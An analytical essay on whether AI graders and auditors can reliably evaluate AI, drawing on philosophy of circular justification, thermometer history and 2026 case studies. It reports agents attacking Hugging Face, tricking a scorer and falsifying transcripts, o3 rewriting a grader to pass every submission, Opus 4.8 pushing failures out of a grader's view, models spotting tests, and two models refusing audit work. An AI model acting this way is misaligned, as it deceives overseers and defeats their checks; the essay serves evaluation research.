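Alston argues that a circular argument of this kind can still justify its conclusion. Suppose that seeing a goldfinch justifies the belief that one is there, as long as nothing counts against it. The observer then doesn't have to prove first that eyesight is reliable, and can use a long record of correct sightings to prove it later. Requiring the proof first would start a regress, because the proof would rely on a source that needed its own proof. But Alston accepts that the argument can't rationally persuade anyone who really doubts the senses, since that person would doubt the premises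 too. He also saw that people could defend any source this way. In a later passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes, he concedes that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its own record can show that it is, so the argument doesn't help separate trustworthy sources from the rest.

Many philosophers think Alston allows too much, and an example Jonathan Vogel published in 2000 shows why. Titelbaum discusses it in detail in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne has a reliable fuel gauge but no evidence that it is reliable. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is right. She does this day after day without ever looking in the tank, and eventually concludes from these apparent successes that the gauge is reliable. An evaluator who measures a grader's accuracy against labels from the same model reasons the same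 way.

Stewart Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) retells one of his examples, in which Cohen's son worries that a red-looking table in a shop may be white under red lights. Cohen reasons that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't white under red lights. The reasoning seems worthless, because the table would look red under those lights too. An evaluator would make the same mistake by reasoning that a grader accepted an answer, so the answer is right, so its confident tone didn't fool the grader.

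If we trusted a source only after establishing that it is reliable, we would eventually run out of sources to check with. Establishing reliability requires knowing that some of the source's outputs are true, which takes another source that also needs checking. The philosopher James Van Cleve concludes that we must either allow some circular support or know nothing at all. Others propose positions between these two. Crispin Wright holds that people are entitled to rely on a few fundamental sources, such as perception, without evidence. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that modest restrictions on Roxanne's style of reasoning are enough and that a blanket ban is unwarranted.

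Checking AI with AI is harder to defend than checking perception with perception or memory with memory. Alston defends circular checks for what he calls basic sources, for which every otherwise good argument for their reliability uses premises from the source itself. AI is not a basic source as long as evaluators can run code, wait for outcomes or ask people who work without it. Evaluators also have specific reasons to doubt AI graders, which often favour their own output and share errors with the models they grade. Few people have comparable reasons to doubt their eyesight. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a circular argument can't restore confidence in a source once there is a reason to doubt it.

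Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, describes a traveller who meets a stranger. The stranger may be a knight, who always answers correctly; a knave, who always answers wrongly; or a fool, who answers at random. The traveller asks whether the stranger is a knight and believes the answer. Barnett argues that this is a mistake because the traveller had no reason before asking to believe the stranger about anything, so believing an answer about the weather would be just as mistaken. If he is right, using one model to grade another company's model doesn't solve the problem on its own, because the evaluator also needs evidence that the grader is reliable.

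### Whether the check could have returned bad news

Thomas Reid observed in the eighteenth century that it is useless to ask a man whether he is honest, because he will say yes either way. Titelbaum builds a general test on this idea. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if it meets three conditions:

1. At the start, the investigator has no justification for believing the claim.
2. The investigator knows that the investigation will not justify rejecting the claim.
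3. The investigator knows that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify believing it.

Titelbaum argues that no correct theory of justification would allow such an investigation. In his example, a king has heard that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if the rumour is true and convincing inventions if it is false. The rumour and the stories are all true, but the king has learned nothing, because he would have heard much the same stories if the rumour were false.

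Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis of Roxanne's mistake and doubted it. He noted that people know they are conscious, even though no check they make could show that they aren't. Titelbaum replies that nobody ever starts out lacking justification for that belief, so the first condition fails. The reply works. Evaluators, by contrast, do start out not knowing whether a model is calibrated.

For an evaluator, the possibility of bad news is a matter of degree. What counts is how much more often a calibrated model passes the check than a miscalibrated one does:

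$$\frac{P(\text{calibrated} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{miscalibrated} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{calibrated})}{P(\text{miscalibrated})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{calibrated})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{miscalibrated})}.$$

Suppose a model claims to be right 95% of the time. The check with 53 correct labels passes it in 95% of cases if the claim is true, and in 20% of cases if the model is right only 85% of the time. The last fraction is therefore 95% divided by 20%, or 4.75. An evaluator who thought the two possibilities equally likely would be about 83% sure the model was calibrated after a pass, and about 6% sure after a failure. For Roxanne's check the fraction is 1, because a broken gauge is as likely to pass as a good one, so she should be no more confident after the check than before it.

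The sceptic's conclusion therefore doesn't follow. The fourth premise holds for a source that nothing outside it can contradict. If something outside the source can contradict it, a pass is evidence, though perhaps weak, even when the procedure uses AI. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* wrongly treats two judgements of the same kind as one judgement. An accountant who checks another's sums is also doing arithmetic, but can still find the other's mistakes. Calibrating a grader against human labels also adds information that no model supplied. *Circularity*, a study of inductive reasoning in science, points out that circles can be harmless, so anyone who finds one still has to assess whether it is harmful.

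Titelbaum's definition covers only investigators who know in advance that their investigation can't produce bad news. Evaluators can be in that position without knowing it. If a grader makes the same error as the model it grades, its grading will never expose that error, even if the evaluator believes it could. One way to check for this is to run the whole procedure on models with known faults and see whether it detects them. Even if it detects all 20 of 20 planted faults, it could still miss up to about 14% of similar faults (at 95% confidence), and real faults may be harder to detect.

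### From self-checks to experiments

A grader that checks its own verdicts is in nearly the same position as Roxanne, but it can detect random errors. If it makes random errors on 10% of items, two independent passes will disagree on 18% of them. If it makes the same errors every time, the passes will agree completely. The same distinction applies to eyesight. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that the alternative to reliable eyesight is eyesight that goes wrong at random, which people would notice because it would give them many inconsistent beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that eyesight might instead go wrong systematically, and people would then still believe it reliable. Self-checks can therefore reveal random errors but not systematic ones, and confident errors are often systematic.

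How much a grader from another company adds depends on how much its errors overlap with the model's. In the earlier example, the model and grader each accept one false claim in five, and the grader accepts every right answer. Each answer has an 80% chance of being right before grading.

| Correlation between errors | Wrong answers the grader rejects | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
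| 0 | 80% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 91% |
| 0.39 | 49% | 89% |
| 0.69 | 25% | 84% |
| 1 | 0% | 80% |

In the last row, the grader's approval adds no evidence, as if the model were grading itself. At the average correlations researchers have measured, approval is evidence, though weaker than it looks. Disagreement between the models proves an error, but agreement has several possible explanations. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) lists three: the models may have reasoned independently, seen the same test questions in training, or learned the same way of deciding from shared training. An evaluator can't tell which explanation is right from agreement alone.

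An experiment can show that an AI is wrong, whatever its makers or graders believe. If a model predicts that a chemical synthesis will work and the flask contains something else, the prediction has failed even if other models share the same error. For the test to be reliable, someone has to define failure before the experiment, and the AI that made the prediction shouldn't be the only one to interpret the result. Otherwise the evaluator is again relying on the AI's own judgment.

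A correct conclusion from an experiment also doesn't prove that the AI used the data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) shows that for any run of an AI agent, another agent could behave identically on the original data but react differently if the data changed. An evaluator who sees only the original run can't tell the two apart. The remedy is to rerun the agent on altered versions of the problem, including one where the data support a different answer and one where the evidence is missing. An agent that follows the evidence should change its answer when the data change, and a sound grader should score the changed answer above one that sticks to the old answer key. The method can therefore reveal faults in the grader as well as the agent.

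The fourth case, an AI that finds errors for people to confirm, is the least circular use of AI in evaluation, because the result hardly depends on the AI's reliability. The updated model discussed earlier gave 600 answers at 95% confidence and got 90 wrong. If it were calibrated, about 30 would be wrong, and the chance of 40 or more errors would be below 5%. An AI that found only 40 of the 90 errors would therefore be enough to show that the model was overconfident, provided people confirmed each error from evidence they could check themselves. They would also reject the AI's false alarms, which would waste their time but not change the count.

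The same search can't show that a model is calibrated. If people confirm 20 errors, the true number is at least 20 and could be 90. A low count might mean that the model is calibrated or that the searching AI has the same blind spots, and people can tell which only by checking a random sample of the answers the searching AI didn't flag.

### Thermometers before there was a trusted thermometer

The history of temperature measurement is the best precedent for checking unproven instruments with other unproven instruments. The philosopher Hasok Chang reconstructs this history in his book *Inventing Temperature*, and NYU lecture notes of the same name reproduce his main evidence. Early researchers couldn't observe temperature as a number, so they inferred it from something visible, such as the height of a column of mercury. To do that, they needed a law connecting the two, but they couldn't test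 the law without already knowing the temperature.

The difficulty was practical, because thermometers disagreed. Researchers marked each one 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, but when a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer read 26. Jean-André De Luc tried to settle the matter in 1772 by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water and calculating what the temperature should be. When he calculated 40 degrees, mercury read 38.6 and alcohol read 33.7, so he chose mercury. His calculation assumed that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, which John Dalton disputed. Pierre-Simon Laplace argued for air thermometers instead, but he relied on a theory that heat is a fluid, which physicists later abandoned.

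In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault devised a test of thermometers that needed no theory of heat. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Either mercury or air thermometers could have failed this test, and the mercury ones did. When an air thermometer showed 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass showed 354°C and one made of crystal showed 360.5°C. Thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other, even above 300°C.

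Regnault had used mercury thermometers, though they were discredited, to help establish a better instrument, the air thermometer. He placed them inside the air thermometer to measure the temperature of the air in some thin tubes. Chang defends this. The tubes held so little air that an error there could barely affect the result, and mercury was consistent enough at the temperatures involved. The test also applied to the final readings, however they were produced.

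Consistency does not prove truth, though. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that Regnault showed only that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals. Two types might both have passed his test and still disagreed, or every type might have failed. Ernst Mach later argued that there was no fact about which fluid expands evenly until scientists chose a standard.

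Chang's wider idea is epistemic iteration, in which researchers start from an imperfect position and use its results to correct it. In one of his examples, which the NYU notes explain, researchers mix hot and cold liquids in a vessel whose own temperature distorts the result. They start with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two liquids, measure the mixture, bring the vessel to the measured temperature and repeat. Suppose the true temperature is 60 degrees, the vessel starts at 50, and its heat capacity is a quarter of the liquid's. The successive readings are 58, 59.6 and 59.92. Each round removes four-fifths of the remaining error, because the liquid has four-fifths of the total heat capacity.

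If the thermometer reads two degrees too high throughout, the readings settle just as neatly, but on 62. Repetition removes the vessel's error because the liquid keeps correcting it, while nothing in the procedure corrects the thermometer. AI graders that revise their verdicts based on one another's could likewise converge on a figure that still contains every error they share.

### What carries over to AI graders

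Regnault's test assumes that a body has only one temperature at a time. The equivalent assumption holds for questions with a definite answer, since an answer can't be both right and wrong. It holds much less clearly for essays or advice, where competent people disagree and graders may differ without any being faulty.

Evaluators can also copy the consistency test, as SAGE does when it checks 13 models' verdicts for internal consistency. Like Regnault, they can give unproven instruments only minor roles, for example by having an AI judge 50 answers out of 1,000. Programs that run, proofs that a computer verifies and recorded outcomes can anchor a grader, much as the fixed points of freezing and boiling water anchored everyone's temperature scale. It is harder to show that a grader is reliable where no such anchors exist, because one that does well on mathematics may do badly on medical advice.

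When AI checks AI, the condition that errors have separate causes mostly fails. Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much clay shrank. His critics preferred other standards, such as the time a hot object took to cool and the expansion of air. According to the NYU notes, Chang judged that each of the critics' standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. Such agreement is evidence of accuracy when the methods work as differently as cooling and the expansion of air, which have little reason to go wrong together. Realists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, explain the agreement by saying that the methods respond to the same facts. Language models may instead agree because they learn from much of the same text, and their measured errors overlap far more than would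 be expected by chance.

Mercury also expands the same way whatever a nearby air thermometer reads, but developers train models on other models' outputs and on graders' approval, so agreement between models can rise while accuracy stays the same. Likewise, a grader trained for consistency can pass Regnault's kind of test without becoming more accurate. Regnault could also rely on air to behave the same way from year to year, while companies replace their models within months. Evaluators can partly restore this stability by keeping an old grader whose weights they hold, but they can't undo the shared training.

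These differences weaken the comparison with instruments, and the comparison with human experts has limits too. Duede argues that neither scientists' reasons for trusting instruments nor their reasons for trusting experts are enough to justify trust in deep learning, which needs its own principles. The history of thermometers shows that people can improve instruments without first having a perfect one, but this is no assurance that AI graders will improve one another, because they lack the conditions that made agreement informative in Regnault's case.

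### Questions that nobody asks

When evaluators rely on AI, it also influences which questions they ask. Suppose an evaluator asks an AI which subjects a calibration test should cover, and the list leaves out drug interactions. Even if every label in the test were correct, the test could not reveal that the model's confidence about drug interactions no longer matches its accuracy.

A team may protect against this less well than it seems to, because the order in which people and AI contribute can matter more than how good either is. Suppose that each of three evaluators working alone would overlook an important subject 30% of the time. If their oversights are independent, all three miss it 2.7% of the time. Now suppose they start from an AI-written list that omits the subject 20% of the time, less often than any of them would. If each evaluator notices an omission one time in five, the team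 misses the subject about 10% of the time. If they instead write their own lists first and then add the AI's, they miss it about 0.5% of the time, assuming that the AI's omissions are independent of theirs.

Assumptions in the design of a test can hide problems too. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) proposes that evaluators first state exactly what ability a test should detect, then ask whether a system without that ability could pass. For example, a model that always states 95% confidence would pass a calibration test on which it gets 95% of the questions right, even though it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. An AI that writes questions like those in its training data could easily produce such a test.

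Sources that seem separate can also share an origin. An evaluator might confirm a suspicion with a colleague, a literature summary and a web search that all repeat the same model's claim. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that opaque AI challenges the accepted account of science as a network of trust between people. Someone who trusts a colleague's report normally assumes that the colleague could have found out if it was wrong.

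If evaluators could get evidence about AI only through AI, AI would become a basic source in Alston's sense, and they would have to defend it as people defend perception. But evaluators still have some evidence that doesn't come through AI. Patients have bad reactions to drugs, programs crash and forecasts fail, whether or not anyone thought to test for these failures. This evidence comes late, though, and an evaluator has to hear about the failure and connect it with the model.

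### People were never independent either

One reply to the sceptic is that evaluators never had the independence they now fear losing. Experts learn from the same textbooks, borrow each other's assumptions and defend their own earlier views. SAGE's developers note that human annotators miss subtle errors in long answers, and some human-written benchmark labels have turned out to be wrong. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) concludes that researchers should validate any measure against stated criteria, without privileging humans over AI, since both are fallible.

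The reply defeats any argument that holds AI evaluation to a standard human evaluation has never met. If relying on imperfect sources made a verdict worthless, every verdict reached before language models existed would be worthless too. The bad-news test also applies equally to human and AI evaluators, since a human panel that always approves its own earlier decisions is as useless as Roxanne's check.

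Evaluators may still lose something when AI replaces people, because the value of a second check depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose an AI grader accepts 75% of a model's wrong answers. A person who misses 40% of wrong answers, independently of the grader, would leave 30% undetected. A second AI that misses only 30% would leave the same share undetected if the grader had also missed all of those. The person would therefore be just as useful despite being less accurate. This depends on the person's mistakes being independent of the grader's, so the person's advantage shrinks if they read the grader's opinion first.

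## What happened when evaluators delegated analysis to AI

In the summer of 2026, three investigators had to reconstruct what more than a thousand AI agents had done over several days. The records were far too long for them to read, so they left most of the reading to another AI. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, describes the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and explains at unusual length how far the investigators trusted them.

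In July, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark began exchanging messages without permission, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for ways to trick the benchmark's automated scorer.

### How the investigation worked

Two of the three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, came from METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, did most of the transcript analysis. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

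*Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) estimates that the transcripts alone were as long as about 10,000 novels. At a novel a day, one person would need 27 years to read them. Three people working for six days could have read 18 novels' worth, or less than 0.2%. A random sample wouldn't have helped much, because the average transcript was as long as seven or eight novels.

The investigators therefore used analysis agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. The rest had run on a research model that OpenAI had since withdrawn even from its own researchers, so the investigators couldn't question it. OpenAI supplied the computing credits they used, about $400,000 worth, and raised their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

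Much of the analysis followed the same steps:

1. The investigators named a behaviour, such as deceiving people. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in pieces and listed the most relevant entries, with an explanation and a rating from 1 to 5 for each.
2. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others. Sometimes it sent out further agents to read a whole transcript and answer questions about it.
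3. The analysis agent wrote up its conclusions and the most striking examples.
4. The investigators read the write-up and checked what they could against the transcripts.

The investigators ran twelve of these sweeps on the full set of transcripts. Across the sweeps and other tasks, the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Much of it was hard to follow, and it often didn't highlight the most important findings. AI had greatly reduced the amount of reading, but there was still more than three people could manage, and for three of the twelve sweeps the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the output.

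### Errors and how they came to light

METR gives two examples of errors by analysis agents. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another made up several differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them as findings.

OpenAI found another error by repeating the work. During the second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts and wanted to know how much of the attack these covered. An analysis agent took 15 random messages about the attack and tried to find the transcript each one came from. It found three. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six, so the agent had missed at least half of the transcripts it could have found. The error did little harm here. OpenAI's own larger check put the coverage at roughly 30%, which still meant that most of the activity was missing.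 OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts from a broader search.

The investigators learned from those transcripts, on their third visit, that a name they kept seeing in the messages belonged to an agent, whose successor had organised much of the work. Until then, they had thought it referred to a phase of some large project. Ryan Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the team also learned only on that visit how the agents had divided their efforts, and that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The team reached a decent understanding of many of these points only on the last day.

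An earlier sweep for deception had missed the falsified transcripts. The investigators came across them in follow-up work, then ran a sweep designed to find them, which found 96. That sweep also missed some, including falsification by the agent that had set up the message board, so the true number is higher than 96 by an unknown amount.

A sweep covers only the questions somebody has thought to ask. Sloan, in *Digital pantograph*, points out that people who read documents themselves also find new questions, which matters a great deal in an investigation. People who read only summaries get fewer chances to notice something they weren't looking for.

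The wording of a question could also change the answer. One sweep found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also covered some other ways of cheating the scorer. METR thinks the 20% figure is too low because GPT-5.6 Sol interpreted the question narrowly. A reader who saw only one of these figures would not have known how much it depended on the definition.

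The investigators checked the agents' work by hand, but most of the passages they read were ones the agents had picked out. Checking those can expose false alarms but not what the agents overlooked. The investigators also read some randomly chosen passages, which could in principle reveal oversights, but these were a tiny fraction of the total.

The analysis was easiest to trust where its results could be checked against outside evidence. The transcripts didn't record when each action took place, so analysis agents helped build a method for estimating the times. OpenAI then looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were right to within a few minutes. In about 139,000 further tests, a known time was hidden and estimated from the others, with a median error of 12 seconds. METR warns that these tests came disproportionately from stretches where many times were known, and the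 worst estimate was about nine hours off. The investigators still knew roughly how accurate the timings were and where they were likely to fail, but they had no comparable figure for most of the agents' other conclusions.

### A second reviewer that made things worse

In the most revealing failure, an analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that another agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The other agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description.

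The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case. It suggested that the first agent might have exaggerated the problem, because the attacker had approval from "the board" and might have believed that the repository's owner approved too. The board was the message board where the agents were planning the attack. Albergotti compares this reasoning to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had agreed to the robbery.

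METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often took on the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, plausibly because a transcript contains many pages of the agent's own reasoning, including its excuses, and very little from anyone who disagrees. METR worries that the anecdotes in its report may therefore present the agents too favorably. They may also make the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were, since the agents often described their own work that way in their messages.

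The second opinion moved the verdict further from the truth. Both reviewers ran on the same model and read the same one-sided record, so they were likely to be biased in the same direction. METR saw no evidence that either had lied. The investigators caught the problem because they looked into this episode themselves. For many other anecdotes, they couldn't read enough of the transcript to confirm what had happened.

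The same habit could affect a calibration check, though METR didn't test for this. If an analysis agent accepts a model's reasons along with its conclusions, it may also accept the model's certainty and report a confident mistake as an established fact.

### What the investigators concluded about their method

METR lists three ways relying on analysis agents limits its findings. The agents probably made errors that nobody caught. Their biases probably shaped the investigators' impressions, partly in ways that are hard to predict. The agents could also have lied. GPT-5.6 Sol had knowingly taken part in unwanted activity during the incident, and METR suggests that reading about agents helping one another might have made it more inclined to help other agents. The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have noticed any.

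The possibility that an analysis agent lied or was careless matters most when its results are reassuring. The sweeps found that the agents being studied had very rarely reasoned about hiding their actions from people. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, which gives the finding some support. But an analysis agent that overlooked or concealed such reasoning would have written much the same report. The investigators could have learned more by adding a few transcripts known to contain such reasoning and checking whether the analysis agents reported it.

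METR believes that a reasonable human researcher, with similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written far better calibrated reports. Greenblatt likewise describes the agents' output as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had also considered AI agents significantly worse than human experts in judgement and reliability. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models for that report.

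This is direct evidence that the AI tools evaluators depend on can be overconfident, though it comes from experienced users' impressions. Nobody recorded how sure the agents were of each finding and then counted how many findings were right. Nobody analysed the same transcripts without AI either, so the comparison with human researchers is also a judgement. METR adds that better instructions improved the results somewhat.

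METR defends its method by saying that the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time available. This is hard to dispute, since the investigators could have read less than 0.2% of the material themselves. AI gave them a rough account of events that they could correct over three visits. They reported being less confident in this account than in their understanding of simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand. An evaluator who lowers their confidence in this way partly compensates for an overconfident tool, but without labels they can't tell whether they lowered it enough.

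Greenblatt expects the problem to get worse because he thinks AI agents are getting better at large, unwanted projects faster than AI is getting better at helping people understand those projects. This investigation also had advantages that later ones may lack. The agents reasoned in ordinary language and weren't generally much more capable than people, and the investigators had no strong reason to suspect that the analysis agents would sabotage the work. The analysis agents struggled to explain what had happened even though they were about as capable as the agents they were studying. This shows that a more capable analysis agent may not be enough, though one investigation can't establish a trend.

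### Testing AI auditors against human labels

The investigators had no answer key, but *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) used one. In October 2025, METR had human reviewers label misbehaviour in transcripts of agents working on its benchmarks. Hall and Thompson gave these transcripts to two models that METR had originally tested (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They compared the models' verdicts with the reviewers'.

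An auditor that flags more transcripts catches more misbehaviour but also raises more false alarms. Hall and Thompson allowed each auditor to flag 5% of the innocent transcripts. At that rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (an agent cheating on its task) and around 80% of the sandbagging (an agent hiding what it can do).

Some of the cheating was easy to recognise. OpenAI's o3 model noticed that its program shared some code with the official grader, and changed that code so that every submission would pass. It wrote in its reasoning that the scorer would now treat every submission as correct. All the auditors agreed with the human reviewers about this case.

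These results are encouraging, but the sandbagging was mostly artificial. Researchers had typically told a model to sabotage its task and then removed those instructions from its reasoning. Sandbagging that a model came up with by itself could look different. Two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson had kept METR's original instructions so that the results would be comparable, and they suspect that a different prompt would have worked.

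### When misconduct is rare

Even a 5% false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong when misconduct is rare. Suppose an auditor with that rate catches 98% of misconduct, and 1% of 10,000 logs contain any. It flags 98 of the 100 logs with misconduct and 495 of the 9,900 without it, so only about one flag in six is right.

| Logs with misconduct | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
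|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of 10,000 | 980 | 450 | 69% |
| 100 of 10,000 | 98 | 495 | 17% |
| 10 of 10,000 | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

A reviewer who needed half an hour per log would spend almost 300 hours on the 593 flags in the middle row, including about 250 hours on logs with no misconduct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% for half the flags to be right, and a threshold that strict would also miss more misconduct.

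Rare behaviour caused this problem in the Hugging Face investigation too. False alarms hardly affected the count of agents that joined the attack, because more than half of the agents joined. But when GPT-5.6 Sol searched for agents that had considered alerting a human, it returned ten examples, and only three to six were real. Even seven false alarms would be only about half a percent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, but they would make up most of the results.

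Hall and Thompson conclude that current auditors aren't good enough where people must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The second part needs a qualification when misconduct is rare. In the example, the auditor flags 5.93% of all logs. The correction that recovers a model's true accuracy from a grader's verdicts works here as well, with the detection rate in place of $T$ and the false-alarm rate in place of $F$:

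$$\frac{0.0593 - 0.05}{0.98 - 0.05} = 0.01.$$

That is the true figure of 1%. But if the evaluator believes the false-alarm rate is 4%, one percentage point too low, the same formula gives about 2%, and if the evaluator believes it is 6%, one point too high, the result is below zero. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within half a point would take about 7,300 human-labeled innocent logs. Having people read the 593 flagged logs and count the real cases would be much quicker.

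### Why catching misconduct is a different task

An auditor that is good at catching misconduct may still be poor at noticing miscalibration. Misconduct often leaves traces in a single log. The o3 transcript, for example, contained the altered code and o3's explanation of what the change would do. Overconfidence is usually not visible in this way, because a wrong answer given with 95% confidence can read exactly like a right one. An auditor has to know the correct answer to tell them apart.

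A single wrong answer doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, because even a calibrated model should be wrong on about one in twenty of the answers it gives with 95% confidence. Detecting miscalibration requires counting right and wrong answers over many cases. An AI auditor could therefore recognise every instance of cheating and still miss a loss of calibration, either because it makes the same mistakes as the model or because nobody asked it to count.

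The two tasks overlap when an agent reports on its own work. If it says it is certain its program passes every test, but the log shows three failures, an auditor can tell the confidence is unjustified without any outside knowledge. Companies can test for this kind of overconfidence fairly cheaply, but progress on it may not extend to other kinds.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, contains a possible example. Anthropic tested the model for overconfidence as part of its checks on honesty in agentic work, and reports a tenfold drop from the previous version, Opus 4.7. But people who tried the model before its release complained that it was overconfident and too argumentative about factual claims. Anthropic notes that some of this feedback doesn't fit its measurements, but doesn't think it seriously contradicts them. Both findings could be correct, since a model can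 become more careful about reporting its own work while staying too sure of its facts. An evaluator who saw only the tenfold improvement could think that overconfidence had nearly disappeared.

### When a model helps to evaluate itself

The Hugging Face investigators used an OpenAI model to study OpenAI's agents because they had little choice. AI companies also routinely use their own models to evaluate their own models. The clearest admission came in February 2026, when Anthropic disclosed in a system card that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped debug its own evaluation software.

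Anthropic acknowledges in the card that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers didn't intend, could influence the tools meant to measure its abilities. Anthropic thinks this risk was not significant because it considers models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent aims of their own, and because it found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6.

The second reason is partly circular, because some of that evidence came from evaluations, and the model had worked on the evaluation software. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an outside analysis, argues that the card acknowledges this circularity without resolving it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who credits Anthropic with disclosing more than most companies would but says transparency can't replace oversight. Wildeford wants independent evaluators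 with real authority.

However, UK AISI and two outside companies, Apollo Research and Andon Labs, also tested Opus 4.6, and Anthropic looked for problems in the model's training data and internal activity. A model that had tampered with one set of evaluations would have had to get past these checks as well.

Anthropic's assessment concentrates on a model with bad intentions, but honest debugging may be the more common danger for calibration. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Its grader wrongly rejects 20 right answers and wrongly accepts 20 wrong ones, so measured accuracy is still 80%. An engineer asks the model to find out why the grader is failing some good answers. The model fixes all 20 wrongful rejections, and measured accuracy rises to 82%. Every fix was correct, but the figure is now two points too high because nobody looked for wrongful acceptances.

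If the model also grades 50 of its rejected wrong answers as correct and changes the grader to accept them, measured accuracy rises to 87%. This can happen without dishonesty if the model repeats its earlier mistakes. Nothing in the card suggests that it did happen, but a hurried team that accepted code changes it didn't fully understand would find such a mistake hard to spot. An evaluator could guard against it by checking as many accepted answers as rejected ones and keeping a set of human-labeled answers that the model can't change.

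### Current practice at Anthropic

Three months later, Claude models did much of the assessment of Opus 4.8. For each model it assessed, Anthropic ran about 2,600 sessions in which an AI investigator tried to provoke bad behaviour in simulated situations, and a separate AI judge scored what happened. The investigators were Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safety restrictions. Tools based on Opus 4.7 also summarised several hundred thousand transcripts from training, and researchers read some of the summaries and related transcripts.

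The two investigators generally agreed. Switching from one to the other would never have turned a significant result in favour of one model into a significant result against it. This shows that the findings didn't depend on the quirks of a single Claude model, but both investigators could share a bias that comparing them wouldn't reveal.

Mythos Preview also reviewed a near-final draft of the alignment assessment, as Mythos 5 later did for the September 2026 card. Mythos Preview found no false statements, but it noticed that no evaluation tested specifically for a model gaming its training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this. Although the review could produce criticism, it was less good at giving a fresh opinion. Unless Anthropic told it not to read earlier reviews, Claude found the Opus 4.7 review and wrote something very similar.

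The card gives one example of how a model can defeat an AI grader. The grader read the last 400 kilobytes of a session's log and told Opus 4.8 to keep working if any tests were failing. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind these messages and concluded that the grader's objection was wrong. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and produced enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the part of the log that the grader could see. Anthropic describes such behaviour as very rare. The company discovered it through a separate monitoring system that reads most of its internal traffic.

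A related weakness is that models may recognise AI-written tests. Opus 4.8 could easily tell fully simulated sessions from real ones, probably because AI-written text contains subtle clues in its style and plot. Anthropic calls this concerning. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, its confidence might also match its accuracy better during the test than in normal use.

People still played a considerable part in the assessment. Anthropic reports that experts read hundreds or thousands of transcripts and spent over a hundred hours in total. It also reports generating tens or hundreds of thousands of transcripts for its evaluations. If the experts read 1,000 transcripts in 100 hours, they spent an average of six minutes on each.

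An experiment on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog suggests that this human reading is worth the time. Researchers ran the company's usual pre-release audit on three models that were deliberate saboteurs. The automated auditing agent alone exposed only one, whether the researchers used its scores or its written report. A human auditor then read some of the transcripts the agent had scored as most concerning and found the evidence needed to catch the other two. The agent had flagged the right transcripts but hadn't drawn the right conclusion from them. Three models are too few to give a reliable detection rate, and because the auditor read only high-scoring transcripts, a saboteur whose transcripts all scored low could have escaped both the agent and the auditor.

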